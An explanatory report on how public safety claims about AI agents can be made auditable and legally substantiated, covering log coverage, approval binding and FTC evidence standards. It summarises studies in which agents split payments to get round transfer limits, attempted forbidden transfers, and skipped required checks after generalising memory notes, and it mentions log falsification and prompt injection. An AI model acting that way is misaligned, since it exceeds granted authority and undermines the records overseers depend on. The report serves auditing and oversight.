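# What evidence should back public safety claims about deployed AI agents

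## What organizations claim about their AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools such as email, payments or code to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. Agents book travel, answer customers, edit software and pay bills. The organizations that build, sell or run them tell the public that the agents are safe, that people supervise them, or that someone has tested or certified them. An organization makes a safety claim when it states or implies that an agent will not cause a certain kind of harm, or that the harm will stay within limits.

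Companies now make safety claims about AI agents to ordinary consumers. *Introducing Muse* (2026) calls Meta's personal agent, which sends email and goes shopping, "safe, secure, private". In *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), OpenAI promised users of its always-on agents, called dots, that it would help "keep important decisions in your hands". It opened dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide in December 2026 (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). The two claims need different evidence because Meta's describes a whole product and OpenAI's describes something the user gets to do.

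### The parts of an agent

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that the term "AI agent" has no settled definition. In practice, people require some minimum level of independence. To be included in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 products, a system had to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own and to change things on a computer as well as read them, among other criteria.

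An agent contains a model, a trained network that takes in text and produces text. Software called a harness feeds the model information, carries out its tool calls and keeps it going from one step to the next. The agent also has permissions and often a memory, which holds notes or transcripts from earlier sessions. The organization adds controls, which are measures to keep the agent within bounds, such as a spending limit, a human approval or a log. Some controls are fixed rules in ordinary software, such as a rule in a payment system that rejects any transfer over a set amount. Others are AI systems that flag suspicious behavior but catch only some of it.

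A hypothetical firm uses an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices and advertises the agent as safe. The agent makes 10,000 payments a day and can pay any invoice of up to $5,000 without human approval. If every invoice were for $5,000, the agent would pay out $50 million a day without anyone checking.

### Who speaks and who relies on it

A model developer trains the model, an agent vendor turns it into a product, and a deploying company uses the product. Sometimes one company does most of this. Meta runs Muse on its own model, Muse Spark, and offers Muse directly to the public. OpenAI offers Presence to businesses and leaves the deploying company to decide what the agent may do, when it needs approval and when a person should take over.

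When different companies develop, supply and deploy an agent, each knows only part of it. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent that a business assembles on a vendor's platform as a joint product, in which neither company fully controls or sees the other's contribution. The invoice firm knows its spending limit and its suppliers but not how the developer trained the model, while the developer has test results but doesn't know who the suppliers are. If the firm advertises the agent as safe because the vendor said so, and the vendor was repeating the developer's claim, none of them has examined the agent that pays the invoices.

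The people who rely on these claims also vary. A consumer decides whether to connect an inbox. A purchasing department compares vendors' answers to a questionnaire, and an auditor may have to test those answers later. The invoice firm's suppliers didn't choose the agent, but they go unpaid when it sends money to the wrong account. A large buyer can demand records before it signs, while a consumer usually has little more than the advertisement.

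### Six kinds of claim

"Our agent is safe" is a *general* claim. Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that it fails before anyone reads the records, because it doesn't specify a policy, a period or the records that would settle it. It is also hard to refute. After a wrong payment, the invoice firm can reply that "safe" never meant flawless. General claims therefore typically fail because they are empty, and readers interpret them as whatever they hope is true.

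*Control* claims are more definite. "A person approves every payment" would be false of the invoice agent, which pays anything up to $5,000 without approval. More often the control exists but achieves little. Meta states that Muse checks with its user before sending an email or making a purchase, and that nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless a separate agent called Sentinel approves it. *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (Axios, 2026) reports that Meta's executives said they were mindful that people who must approve every small action may start approving by reflex. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that approvals users click through can create an "illusion of oversight". If one employee at the invoice firm had to approve all 10,000 payments in an eight-hour day, they would have less than three seconds for each. A person would then be approving every payment,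 as claimed, but the check would provide almost no protection.

A *rate* claim puts a number on the harm, such as "fewer than one wrong payment in a thousand". At 10,000 payments a day, that allows nine wrong payments daily, more than 3,000 a year, and at worst $45,000 a day in misdirected money. A number that is accurate for a test can also be wrong for the agent's actual work. In its 2025 system card for o3 Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, OpenAI reported a perfect refusal score of 1.0 on tasks involving prohibited financial activities, against 0.97 for the previous version. (A system card is a developer's account of a system's risks and tests.) Those scores measure how the agent handles requests it should refuse, not how often it buys the wrong item for an honest customer, and OpenAI treated mistakes of that sort as a separate category of harm.

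An organization that says its agent "has no hidden objectives" is making an *absence* claim, a claim that something does not exist anywhere in the system. Such a claim can be wrong because the organization searched too narrowly or in the wrong place. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) put models in charge of a simulated bank account with a limit of $1,000 per transfer. In one version of the test, the software blocked every forbidden transfer. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, still attempted forbidden transfers in 82% of the scenarios that required some arithmetic. Anyone who counted only completed transfers over the limit would have found none, and could have announced in good faith that the model showed no tendency to overspend.

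A *process* claim, such as "we follow our safety framework", is about the company's conduct. For example, Meta writes that its Safety & Preparedness Reports show how it is managing risk "at every step". A company can follow its framework and still release a harmful agent, since a framework for catastrophic misuse may not cover misdirected invoices. The company also usually writes the framework and sets the threshold for passing. ChannelNews reports in *Meta's New Muse AI Agent Can Send Emails, Make Payments & Shop* that Meta said it believed Muse had reached the minimum safety threshold for release. An outsider would need to know the threshold to judge that claim.

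"Certified to standard X" is a *certificate* claim, which relies on someone else's judgment. Assessors often judge the organization against a control framework, a published set of controls or management requirements. SOC 2 covers service companies' controls, particularly over security and customers' data, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organization manages AI. A newer standard, AIUC-1, covers agents specifically. Intercom, a software company, advertises AIUC-1 certification for its agent, Fin. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry group that keeps a registry of security assessments, announced a trustmark on that registry for AIUC-1 certified companies. The trustmark is meant to help businesses identify providers of "safe, secure, and reliable AI agents".

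A genuine certificate may cover the company's management rather than its agent, a different product from the one the buyer gets, or last year's version. Dates matter because the AIUC-1 standard changes every quarter, as Intercom notes. Intercom also describes itself as a founding technical contributor to the standard. That does not discredit the certificate, but a buyer would want to know it.

### Four questions to keep apart

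Suppose the invoice firm advertises "fewer than one wrong payment in a thousand". This claim raises four questions: whether it is true, whether the firm had grounds for it when it made it, whether anyone independent has checked it, and what readers will take it to mean. People tend to confuse these questions, but answering one does not answer the others.

A firm that never measured its errors might still be right by luck if someone later counts four in 10,000 payments. A firm can also test carefully and publish an honest figure, only for errors to multiply a month later when a big supplier changes its invoice layout. US advertising law is largely concerned with whether a firm had evidence for its claim, since the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expects companies to hold "competent and reliable evidence" before they make such claims.

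It is hard to judge from outside whether a company has good grounds for its claims, as the Muse launch shows. ChannelNews relayed a Reuters report that Meta had delayed the launch after employees testing the agent found security vulnerabilities and ways around its safeguards. Such testing is meant to find faults, so this alone does not make the launch claims false or groundless. What matters is what Meta knew on launch day, after any repairs, and a test report on an earlier version cannot establish that.

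Assurance is a professional form of independent checking in which an independent practitioner judges a statement against stated criteria. Zhao points out that this requires suitable criteria and evidence the practitioner can obtain. A claim that an agent is "safe" supplies no criteria. The claim "A person approved every payment over $5,000 in March" comes much closer to meeting both requirements, provided someone other than the agent recorded the approvals.

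The word "safe" can mean several things to readers. Staufer and colleagues found that the large AI companies report mainly on catastrophic risks and misuse, whereas enterprise platforms treat safety mostly as compliance and data security. A supplier waiting to be paid probably has neither meaning in mind. Even an accurate claim about a control can mislead readers. Meta promises Muse users "a complete audit trail", and some may assume that someone at Meta reads it.

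### Why claims about a model do not carry over to an agent

Much of the published safety evidence is about models, but an agent need not be as safe as the model inside it. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) gives a reason in principle. When a chatbot writes something harmful, the harm is in the text, which developers can train the model not to produce, whereas the harm from an agent's action depends on whether the action stays within the authority that the user granted. The paper writes this condition as auth(*a*) ⊆ *A*, meaning that the authority action *a* exercises has to lie inside the grant *A*. An order to pay $4,800 into a new bank account can read the same whether the supplier really changed banks or a fraudster sent the notice.

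Li and Zhao conclude that training cannot make a model safe in this sense, and that the checks have to be outside the model. The first claim seems too strong, because a deploying firm can write its limits into the agent's instructions, which the model reads. But there is evidence that telling the model its limits is not enough.

In the main part of the bank-account experiment, Yu and colleagues gave each model the same prompts and rules twice, once as a chatbot that could only write and once as an agent with a tool that moved money. The rules forbade splitting a payment to get under the limit. As a chatbot, Llama 3.1 never gave advice that broke the rules. With the tool, it broke or tried to break them in 63% of plain requests and 85% of requests with ambiguous wording, such as prompts that presented a transfer as an internal correction. When asked to move $2,000, the chatbot declined and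 cited the limit, while the agent made two transfers of $1,000. The invoice agent could split the payment for a $9,000 invoice in the same way.

These percentages probably do not transfer to current models, because both models in the study are old. The smaller one, Mistral 7B, gave rule-breaking advice in up to 18% of some chatbot scenarios, so it was not fully safe even as a chatbot. A chatbot's writing and an agent's actions are also not fully comparable. Still, the study's design shows why a chatbot test cannot replace an agent test.

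An agent's permissions affect how much harm it can do, even when the model behaves identically. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. The hidden text may do little damage if the agent has narrow permissions, but it can lead to stolen data if the agent has broad access to files and passwords. If the invoice firm raised its limit from $5,000 to $50,000, the maximum loss from a single unapproved payment would rise tenfold, even with the same model.

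*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) provides the best current evidence on memory, comparing the same models with and without notes from an earlier session. First, an agent did a minor coding chore, such as deleting an outdated to-do file, and when it asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking. The agent wrote itself a note about this. The researchers then loaded the note into a fresh session and gave the agent a high-stakes simulated task, where a careful agent would ask the user or run a check first. Without notes, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skipped that step in fewer than 1% of runs. With notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66 to 81% of runs and Opus in 35 to 58%, depending on the set of tasks. In one simulation, an agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. The agents had turned a remark about one chore into a standing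 rule, without any attacker involved. Of the 599 notes the researchers rated, 93% were broader than what the user had said.

Every one of those scenarios contained a reason to stop, so the percentages do not estimate how often a deployed agent goes wrong. They still cast doubt on the pre-launch test results that companies advertise, because an agent's memory builds up after launch. If the invoice agent keeps notes and a clerk tells it to stop asking about a trivial file, the firm's test results may no longer describe how the agent behaves when it pays suppliers.

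## When a claim about an agent can be checked

If test results from before launch can go out of date, a firm that wants to defend a claim about its agent needs records of what the agent did in use. Most firms have plenty of logs, but an advertised claim rarely determines which of them matter. Zhao proposes settling that before anyone opens a log. On this definition, a claim about an agent is auditable when the firm has specified four things:

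- the policy the agent must follow, and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle the claim, which an auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the decision rule, meaning what in those records would count for or against the claim

"Our agent is safe" contains none of these, so even with every log the invoice firm owns, an auditor couldn't say whether a payment to the wrong account counts against it. An auditable version might be "Every payment over $5,000 that our agent made in March had an employee's prior approval, as version 2 of our payment policy requires." The firm would also name the bank's list of transfers and the payment system's approval log as the records to check, so that an auditor could find out if the claim is false.

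The firm has to set the decision rule before it reads the logs, because otherwise it could choose a rule it knows it passes. Zhao borrows this structure from assurance engagements.

### Three possible verdicts

The method grew out of earlier work on single actions. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked in *Auditable Agents* what an auditor needs in order to decide whether an action complied with a policy. Sometimes the auditor can't decide, because the record lacks a field that the policy depends on. Suppose the invoice firm may pay only into bank accounts that a clerk has verified, and its log holds the supplier and the amount but not the account number. Nobody could tell from the log whether any payment complied, however many payments the firm logged.

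Zhao extends this to claims that every action of some kind met a policy. Such a claim is *contradicted* when the records show that an action violated the policy. If the violation is that something is missing, such as an approval, the record that should contain it must be complete for the period. The claim is *supported* when there is evidence that the records captured every relevant action and each one conforms. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

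A claim that cannot be shown true or false has not passed, because the firm lacks adequate evidence for it. A critic would also have no grounds for calling it false.

### One email claim, five states of the evidence

Zhao illustrates the verdicts with a constructed case in which no real agent ran. A firm's agent reads and summarizes a folder of documents and emails some of them out. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". The auditable version of this claim is that every external email the agent sent with an attachment in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. P-7 requires a signed-in person to approve a permission, called a grant, before the email goes out. The grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes.

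The records come from the agent's own log, an authorization server that issues and logs the grants, and a mail gateway that logs every external delivery.

In state A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It shows that the agent may email any domain, although its task involves a single outside lawyer, and that someone configured an approval step. From this, the auditor can tell what the agent was able to do, but not whether the claim about March is true, because a configuration contains no emails.

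In state B, the auditor has all three logs for email tx-19. The server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged the delivery four seconds later with the same recipient and hash, so this email met the policy. To check the whole claim, the auditor still has to find a matching approval for every other delivery in March.

State C concerns tx-23, an email sent to an outside press address. The agent's chat window logged a confirmation under a user's account, but the authorization server holds no grant for the email. If the server's log is complete, this email alone contradicts the claim. The user may well have meant to send it, but P-7 requires a grant, and the record shows only the logged confirmation.

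For tx-31, in state D, there is again no grant on record, but the server's log for that hour disappeared in a storage migration, and the agent's entry lacks the identifier that would link it to other records. A grant may have existed, so the verdict on this email is undecidable, and an auditor would be wrong to report a violation. The auditor reports the lost log separately, as a record-keeping failure.

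In state E, the agent's log has valid signatures and lists three emails, while the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Who sent the fourth email remains undecidable without another record that identifies the sender.

### Same records, different worlds

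Zhao proves a short lemma that explains why argument cannot close some of these gaps. For example, an agent's log for March might list two emails, both sent with valid grants. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may have sent a third without a grant and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so anyone who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent the third email, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't. A rule that never gives a wrong answer therefore has to return "undecidable".

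The proof assumes that the agent and the team that runs it may omit actions from their own log but never record actions that did not happen. It also assumes that independent systems, such as the gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the agent's team cannot alter those records.

Under this model, refuting a claim is much easier than supporting it. Suppose the claim is that every email had a grant. If the records show an email and a complete grant log has no grant for it, then that email went out without a grant in every history that fits the records, and the auditor doesn't need to check the others. To support the claim, the auditor must rule out every history that contains a hidden violation. Similarly, one payment that broke the policy refutes the claim that all of the invoice agent's March payments complied, but 310,000 compliant entries in the agent's own log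 don't support it, because the agent could have made another payment that it didn't log.

### Three conditions that agents add

Auditors already test whether records are complete, whether someone approved a transaction and whether anyone has tampered with the books. Zhao argues that agents make each test harder, and derives from each a condition that the evidence must meet.

The first condition is coverage, meaning that any violation the agent could commit would change at least one record outside its control. Without coverage, the agent's own logs can't support the claim, however detailed they are. Auditors can check a company's books against its bank statements and with its customers, but often nothing outside an agent records what it does. The invoice firm has an outside record because its bank lists every transfer, but an agent that deletes files may leave no such trace.

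In *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), language models from two vendors read the source code of 16 frameworks for running agents and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the agent's harness. *Hearsay* also reports a gap that nobody had planted in the logs of SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent three at once, the harness refused the reply, asked for a single call, and logged neither the reply nor the refusal. It refused replies for this or one similar reason in 19 of 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The missing entries were attempts rather than completed actions, so they may not matter to a claim about what an agent did, but they would matter to a firm that wants to count how often its agent tried something forbidden.

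Zhao's second condition is that a person's approval must be bound to the exact action. If a clerk clicks "yes" in the agent's chat window, the agent's own software both describes the payment and logs the click. The click doesn't establish that the bank received the same payment the clerk saw. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho (2026) write that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and must be linked to a grant from an authorization server. Their text is an early draft for an internet standard. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops such standards, has since adopted a later version (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026).

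A related draft, *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), describes how the binding could work for a payment. In the proposed scheme, an agent asks a payment service to send £5,000 to a named company, and the service replies with a signed description of that payment. The agent passes the description to an authorization server but cannot change it without breaking the signature. The server checks the signature, obtains the person's approval and issues a token that describes the approved payment. The service pays only if the token matches. This produces a record that the agent did not write, showing that someone approved this amount for this payee.

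This sort of evidence should back Meta's statement that Muse checks with its user before making a purchase. Even the best evidence of this kind would not show whether the user read the request. Zhao would let a person approve a defined batch in advance, so that they don't approve requests by reflex.

The third condition is to test a log's completeness separately from its integrity. Vendors often offer "tamper-proof" logs, which typically use a hash chain in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so a later edit breaks the chain. The chain doesn't detect entries that were missing or false when the log was written. Dai and colleagues made a coding harness falsify its log during recording. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because the harness had computed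 it over the false entries. A separate ledger kept outside the harness exposed the falsification in all 28.

Checking a log against a second record is a much more reliable way to find alterations than reading it carefully. Dai and colleagues altered 115 logs in one place each and showed people the altered copies and the originals. Groups of three readers, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered logs and 42% of the originals. On 84 new runs, with all comparison rules fixed in advance, checking against the outside ledger caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms.

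These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the figures may not carry over to an agent that runs a payments desk for months. The ledger can also contain false information, because it logs what passes between the harness and the model, including any false reports from the harness. In 11 runs, the researchers had the harness report a failed software test to the model as a pass. The ledger revealed all 11 false reports, but only because it also logged the result of the test process itself. For the invoice firm, this suggests that the second record should come from where the money moves.

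### Six common claims

Zhao applies the method to six claims that operators often make, which the table gives in short form. "Over-privilege" means that an agent has more permissions than its task needs.

| Claim | What would settle it | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented." | Run records identify the model, tool definitions and controls, and these match the versions in force | Whether documentation of the model covers the system's controls |
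| "Every external action is logged." | Each action, with its details, matches an independent record in both directions | Whether some action bypassed every recorded path |
| "A person approves every external transmission." | A grant that a person approved covers each action and its details, and was valid at the time | What the person understood; who is legally responsible |
| "The agent follows policy P." | The policy version in force, applied to the records for the two claims above | Rules that depend on meaning |
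| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof." | Signatures match a checkpoint that another party holds, and entries match a record the agent does not write | Whether the log is truly tamper-proof; events that no second record covers |
| "Our evaluation shows the agent catches over-privilege." | The report names the versions tested and compares each data source with a trivial baseline, and a rerun gives the same result | Whether the result holds in a new deployment |

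Zhao demonstrates the evaluation claim on CatchBench, his own group's benchmark for methods of spotting over-privilege. A set of five rules scored 0.654 overall, compared with 0.601 for flagging every agent, on a scale from 0 to 1 that falls with both misses and false alarms. Across six data sources, the rules' score ranged from 0.411 to 0.961, and on two sources they did slightly worse than flagging everything. On another source, a method that looked only at the order in which the configuration lists its tools got a perfect score, which reflects how the dataset was built rather than any skill at finding risky agents. A vendor could truthfully advertise the overall score without disclosing any of these other results.

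The table leaves out some claims that companies make. It has no row for certificates or for absence claims such as "no hidden objectives".

### Weak points of the method

Zhao's group has not tried the method in practice, and the email case is invented. Zhao describes an experiment that has yet to be run, in which researchers would plant known violations among complete records, delete some of the records or fields, and measure how often auditors reach the right verdict and how long they take. Dai and colleagues' results support the part about independent records, but they don't show that auditors could fill in the worksheets or that two auditors would agree.

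A claim about "every" payment is also hard to meet, because a single exception makes it false. The method leaves aside sampling and materiality, the auditor's test of whether an error is big enough to matter, so a firm with one unapproved payment among 310,000 gets the same verdict as a firm with 100,000 unapproved payments. That verdict is right for the literal claim, but it gives little help to a buyer choosing between the two firms. It may also push firms toward rate claims, such as "fewer than one wrong payment in a thousand". The three-verdict rule doesn't cover rate claims, which would need a decision rule based on counting or sampling.

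Much of what people call safety depends on what a text means, which can't be determined from log fields. An auditor can check whether an email had a grant, but not whether it "discloses no identifying information", because that takes a judgment about the text. The method would leave such rules undecidable, however good the logs. A person or another model could judge each email, but the claim would then depend on how reliable that judge is.

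The most serious problem for public claims is probably that an auditable claim is narrower than the advertised one. The March claim leaves out emails without attachments, so it would still be supported if an agent pasted a confidential document into the body of a message. Similarly, "every payment over $5,000 had approval" would still be supported if the agent paid a $9,000 invoice in two unapproved halves. A firm that passes the narrow check but advertises the broad claim gains credibility for something nobody checked. Zhao advises operators to put each public claim in auditable form before publishing it and to keep the completed worksheet with it. This would help only if readers see the narrow wording.

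Independence is also a matter of degree. In the email case, the firm that owns the agent also owns the authorization server and the gateway, but different teams run them. This separation guards against a faulty agent and perhaps a careless team, but not against a firm that wants to mislead. Dai and colleagues have the same problem, because whoever operates their ledger could rewrite it. For one set of runs, they compared the ledger with the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls, and every copy matched exactly. The invoice firm's bank could provide the same kind of outside record for payments.

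The objection that checking slows an agent down is weaker. Nian and colleagues found that checking each action before it runs and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

### What NIST drafts and EU law add

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two drafts in the summer of 2026 that bear on these claims. One, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), offers templates for documentation that companies release to the public. It covers only datasets and models, and leaves entire AI systems to future work because documentation practice there is less mature. It defines a model as only its architecture and parameters, which excludes a filter that screens the model's output and would also exclude an agent's spending limit or approval step. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy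 group, had asked for clearer guidance on whole systems when the draft was still an outline, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*.

Using the templates is voluntary, but a company may claim conformity only if its documentation meets the requirements. For models, the basic template requires only one field, which identifies the model. Evaluation results are optional, so a company could truthfully claim conformity with the basic template while publishing nothing about safety. A more detailed version, the default profile, recommends evaluation results but does not require them. Anyone who claims conformity has to specify which version they used, and a buyer should look for that.

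The other draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), covers testing. It sets out a four-stage method for organizations to design their own assessments of AI systems, including agents. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) Because each organization builds the assessment around its own objectives, a firm's claim that it ran a TEVV-Athlon means little unless it also publishes the design. Zhao quotes the draft's caution that benchmarks "often measure proxies contained in datasets", which was the problem with the perfect score on CatchBench. Public comment on the draft closed on October 6, 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an announcement of separate guidance, describes consistent methods for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

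The European Union goes further and makes logging a legal duty. Article 12 of its AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". The duty applies from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Whether an agent is covered depends on its use, so the duty probably applies to one that screens job applicants but not to one that pays invoices.

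Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who has to write them, so a log written by the agent's own harness might be enough, and that log could omit the disputed action. Article 14 adds that the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Zhao points out that a log of confirmations isn't evidence of either. More detailed logging standards are being developed. In September 2026, the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 was at the final-draft stage, and the European standard prEN 18229-1 was awaiting approval.

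## The legal standard of competent and reliable evidence

US advertising law starts with what a company tells the public. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. It has no exemption for AI, as Sayyed (2026) notes in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom. A practice is deceptive if it involves a misrepresentation or omission that is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to show that the practice actually deceived any particular customer, according to a summary of the case law by the advocacy group Free Press (2026).

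### Evidence before the claim

The FTC explained what this means for evidence in a policy statement appended to its 1984 decision against Thompson Medical, the seller of a painkiller. The FTC reasoned that a company that makes an objective claim about a product also implies that it has a reasonable basis for the claim. Consumers would rely on the claim less if they knew the company had no such basis, so a company without one has misled them about something that matters, even if the product works as advertised.

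The company must have this basis before it publishes the claim. If the invoice firm advertises "fewer than one wrong payment in a thousand" without having counted its errors, it violates Section 5 as soon as the advertisement appears, even if a later count shows that the claim was true. The FTC can also charge a company with making a false claim, and then it doesn't matter when the evidence was produced.

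Evidence gathered after a claim is made has limited uses. The FTC may consider it when deciding whether to bring a case, and it concedes that a complaint is "often inappropriate" when the claim has turned out to be true. It may also use later evidence to judge whether a gap in the company's earlier evidence mattered. If the invoice firm had tested its agent only on large suppliers' invoices, a later test on small suppliers' invoices could show that the gap was harmless. A firm that had tested nothing couldn't use later evidence this way. Later evidence may also persuade the FTC to write a narrower order. A company that guesses right will probably avoid a lawsuit, but it can't count on that because all of these decisions are at the FTC's discretion.

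### Which statements need evidence

The duty covers claims that make "objective assertions". It excludes puffery, the legal term for boasts too vague or subjective to check, such as "the agent your accounts team will love". "Our agent is safe" is harder to classify, and a company might hope it is vague enough to count as puffery.

Calling a payment agent "safe" without evidence is risky, because the FTC expects companies to have evidence for implied claims too. A supplier who reads the word could reasonably conclude that the agent seldom pays the wrong account, which is a factual claim. The firm needs evidence for that interpretation even if it meant something else. The FTC says it will challenge only reasonable interpretations, so the firm wouldn't have to prove that its agent can never fail. But a court could still decide that the word "safe" alone was puffery, depending on the rest of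 the advertisement.

A company that advertises a level of support for its claim, with phrases like "tests prove" or "studies show", must have at least that much support. If the invoice firm says independent tests prove its agent accurate, it needs independent tests, even though a careful count by its own staff might have been enough if it had claimed accuracy without mentioning tests. A company that cites an evaluation to make a safety claim more convincing therefore needs more evidence than it would for the claim alone.

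Clearance by an industry self-regulation group doesn't automatically protect a company from FTC action either, and the FTC makes its own judgment on each case. The same presumably applies to a company whose agent has a trustmark.

### The Workado case

The FTC's case against Workado shows how the agency applies the standard to a claimed test result for an AI product. Workado sells a detector that predicts whether a person or an AI system wrote a text. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the company claimed over 98 percent accuracy across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. In testing, the detector was around 53 percent accurate on AI-generated text that wasn't academic. The head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau called it "no better than a coin toss", according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC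 Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025).

The FTC attributed the gap to the detector's training. Workado told customers that it had developed the detector using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the underlying model was trained to classify only academic writing accurately, while users were submitting marketing text. It charged Workado with making a false or misleading claim and with lacking evidence for the claim when it was made. Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has ruled on them.

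The final order, dated August 21, 2025, forbids Workado from making claims about how well its AI-detection products work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence". The FTC's *Decision and Order* defines this as tests, studies and similar work, or "other evidence based on the expertise of professionals" in the field. Qualified people must have produced and evaluated the evidence objectively, and it must be of a kind "generally accepted in the profession to yield accurate and reliable results".

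A second definition, for competent and reliable *scientific* evidence, has the same two conditions but leaves out "other evidence". Only tests, analyses, research or studies can meet it, whereas an expert's considered opinion might meet the first definition. Workado needs scientific evidence whenever it is appropriate based on the expertise of professionals in the area. For the invoice firm, a security specialist's review of the payment limits might be competent and reliable evidence that the limits exist and make sense, but a claimed error rate would almost certainly need a test.

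The evidence must also be sufficient in "quality, quantity, and timeliness" by the standards of the relevant fields. A large test on the wrong kind of text fails on quality, and a test on only five marketing texts would fail on quantity. Timeliness matters because the order applies each time Workado repeats a claim, so an old test may no longer support a new advertisement. This condition would be hard to meet for an agent whose behavior changes as it accumulates notes. The order also requires Workado to consider "the entire body of relevant and reliable evidence", so it cannot rely only on the one favorable test out of five.

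Workado must keep the data and documents that experts would want in order to assess its evidence, including:

- the test protocols, any changes to them, and the reasons for the methods and metrics
- the test data, its sources and the mix of categories in it
- how Workado processed the test data, and how this differed from its processing of the training data
- the steps it took to avoid overlap between training and test data
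- why the test data is sufficient and appropriate for the expected uses of the product
- every statistical analysis, including preliminary ones

The fifth item is central to the case because a detector's results on academic essays are weak evidence of how it performs on marketing copy. A vendor that tested a payment agent only on tidy, simulated invoices would also have trouble satisfying that item. The order separately requires Workado to keep any study, test or customer complaint that casts doubt on a claim, for five years after it last makes the claim.

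Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to make Workado submit its detector for third-party testing. The FTC declined, replying that a company's evidence "can include independent testing" but that the order already dealt adequately with the conduct. Under this standard, a company may rely on its own tests if qualified people carry them out objectively. The FTC also declined one group's request that Workado disclose the detector's efficacy on its website.

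In its May 2025 description of the proposed order, the FTC wrote that Workado would have to post a statement on its product pages describing its evidence, no later than a day after making a claim. The final order doesn't include this duty. It contains only a cross-reference to a missing provision titled "Public Statement Regarding Competent and Reliable Evidence". The FTC's announcement of the final order lists four duties, and publishing a statement isn't one of them.

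Oddly, the FTC told both groups that it was issuing the order "without any modifications". Crowell & Moring's summary of the proposed order, also from May 2025, doesn't mention the duty either. Perhaps the FTC dropped the duty before Workado signed, and then published an analysis of an older draft. In any case, Workado has to give the FTC its records on request, but it only has to show its customers a notice of the settlement.

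The settlement cost Workado no money. Each later violation could cost it up to $53,088, according to Crowell & Moring.

### How much evidence the invoice agent would need

When an advertisement doesn't indicate how much support it has, and nothing else shows what consumers expect, the FTC weighs six factors. Lawyers call them the Pfizer factors, after the 1972 case against the drug company in which the FTC first set them out. They are the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of developing the evidence, and the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable.

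Health claims can require very strong evidence. In its case against POM Wonderful, a pomegranate juice seller, the FTC required randomized, double-blind, controlled trials for claims about preventing or treating heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. In 2015, a federal appeals court agreed that disease claims need randomized, controlled testing on people, but it rejected the order's requirement of two trials as unjustified in that case. The FTC therefore has to justify the amount of evidence it demands, even for disease claims.

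The FTC (2016), in a policy statement on homeopathic drugs, wrote that it has generally required competent and reliable scientific evidence for "health, safety, or efficacy claims". The cases it cites for this include one on a car-brake product but none on software. The statement therefore leaves open whether a payment agent's "safety" belongs in the same category, and the six factors are the best way to approach that question.

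"Our invoice agent is safe" is an unqualified safety claim that suppliers cannot check before something goes wrong, so the *type of claim* is a reason to require strong evidence. The *product* is another, because the agent makes 10,000 payments a day and a person approves only the large ones. The evidence also has to cover the whole agent, not just the model inside it.

The *consequences of a false claim* are serious, but less serious than those of a false claim about treating a disease. If one payment in a hundred went to the wrong account, 100 suppliers a day would be waiting for their money, and a small supplier might not be able to wait long. But banks can sometimes get a misdirected payment back, while a patient who skips an effective treatment may never get well.

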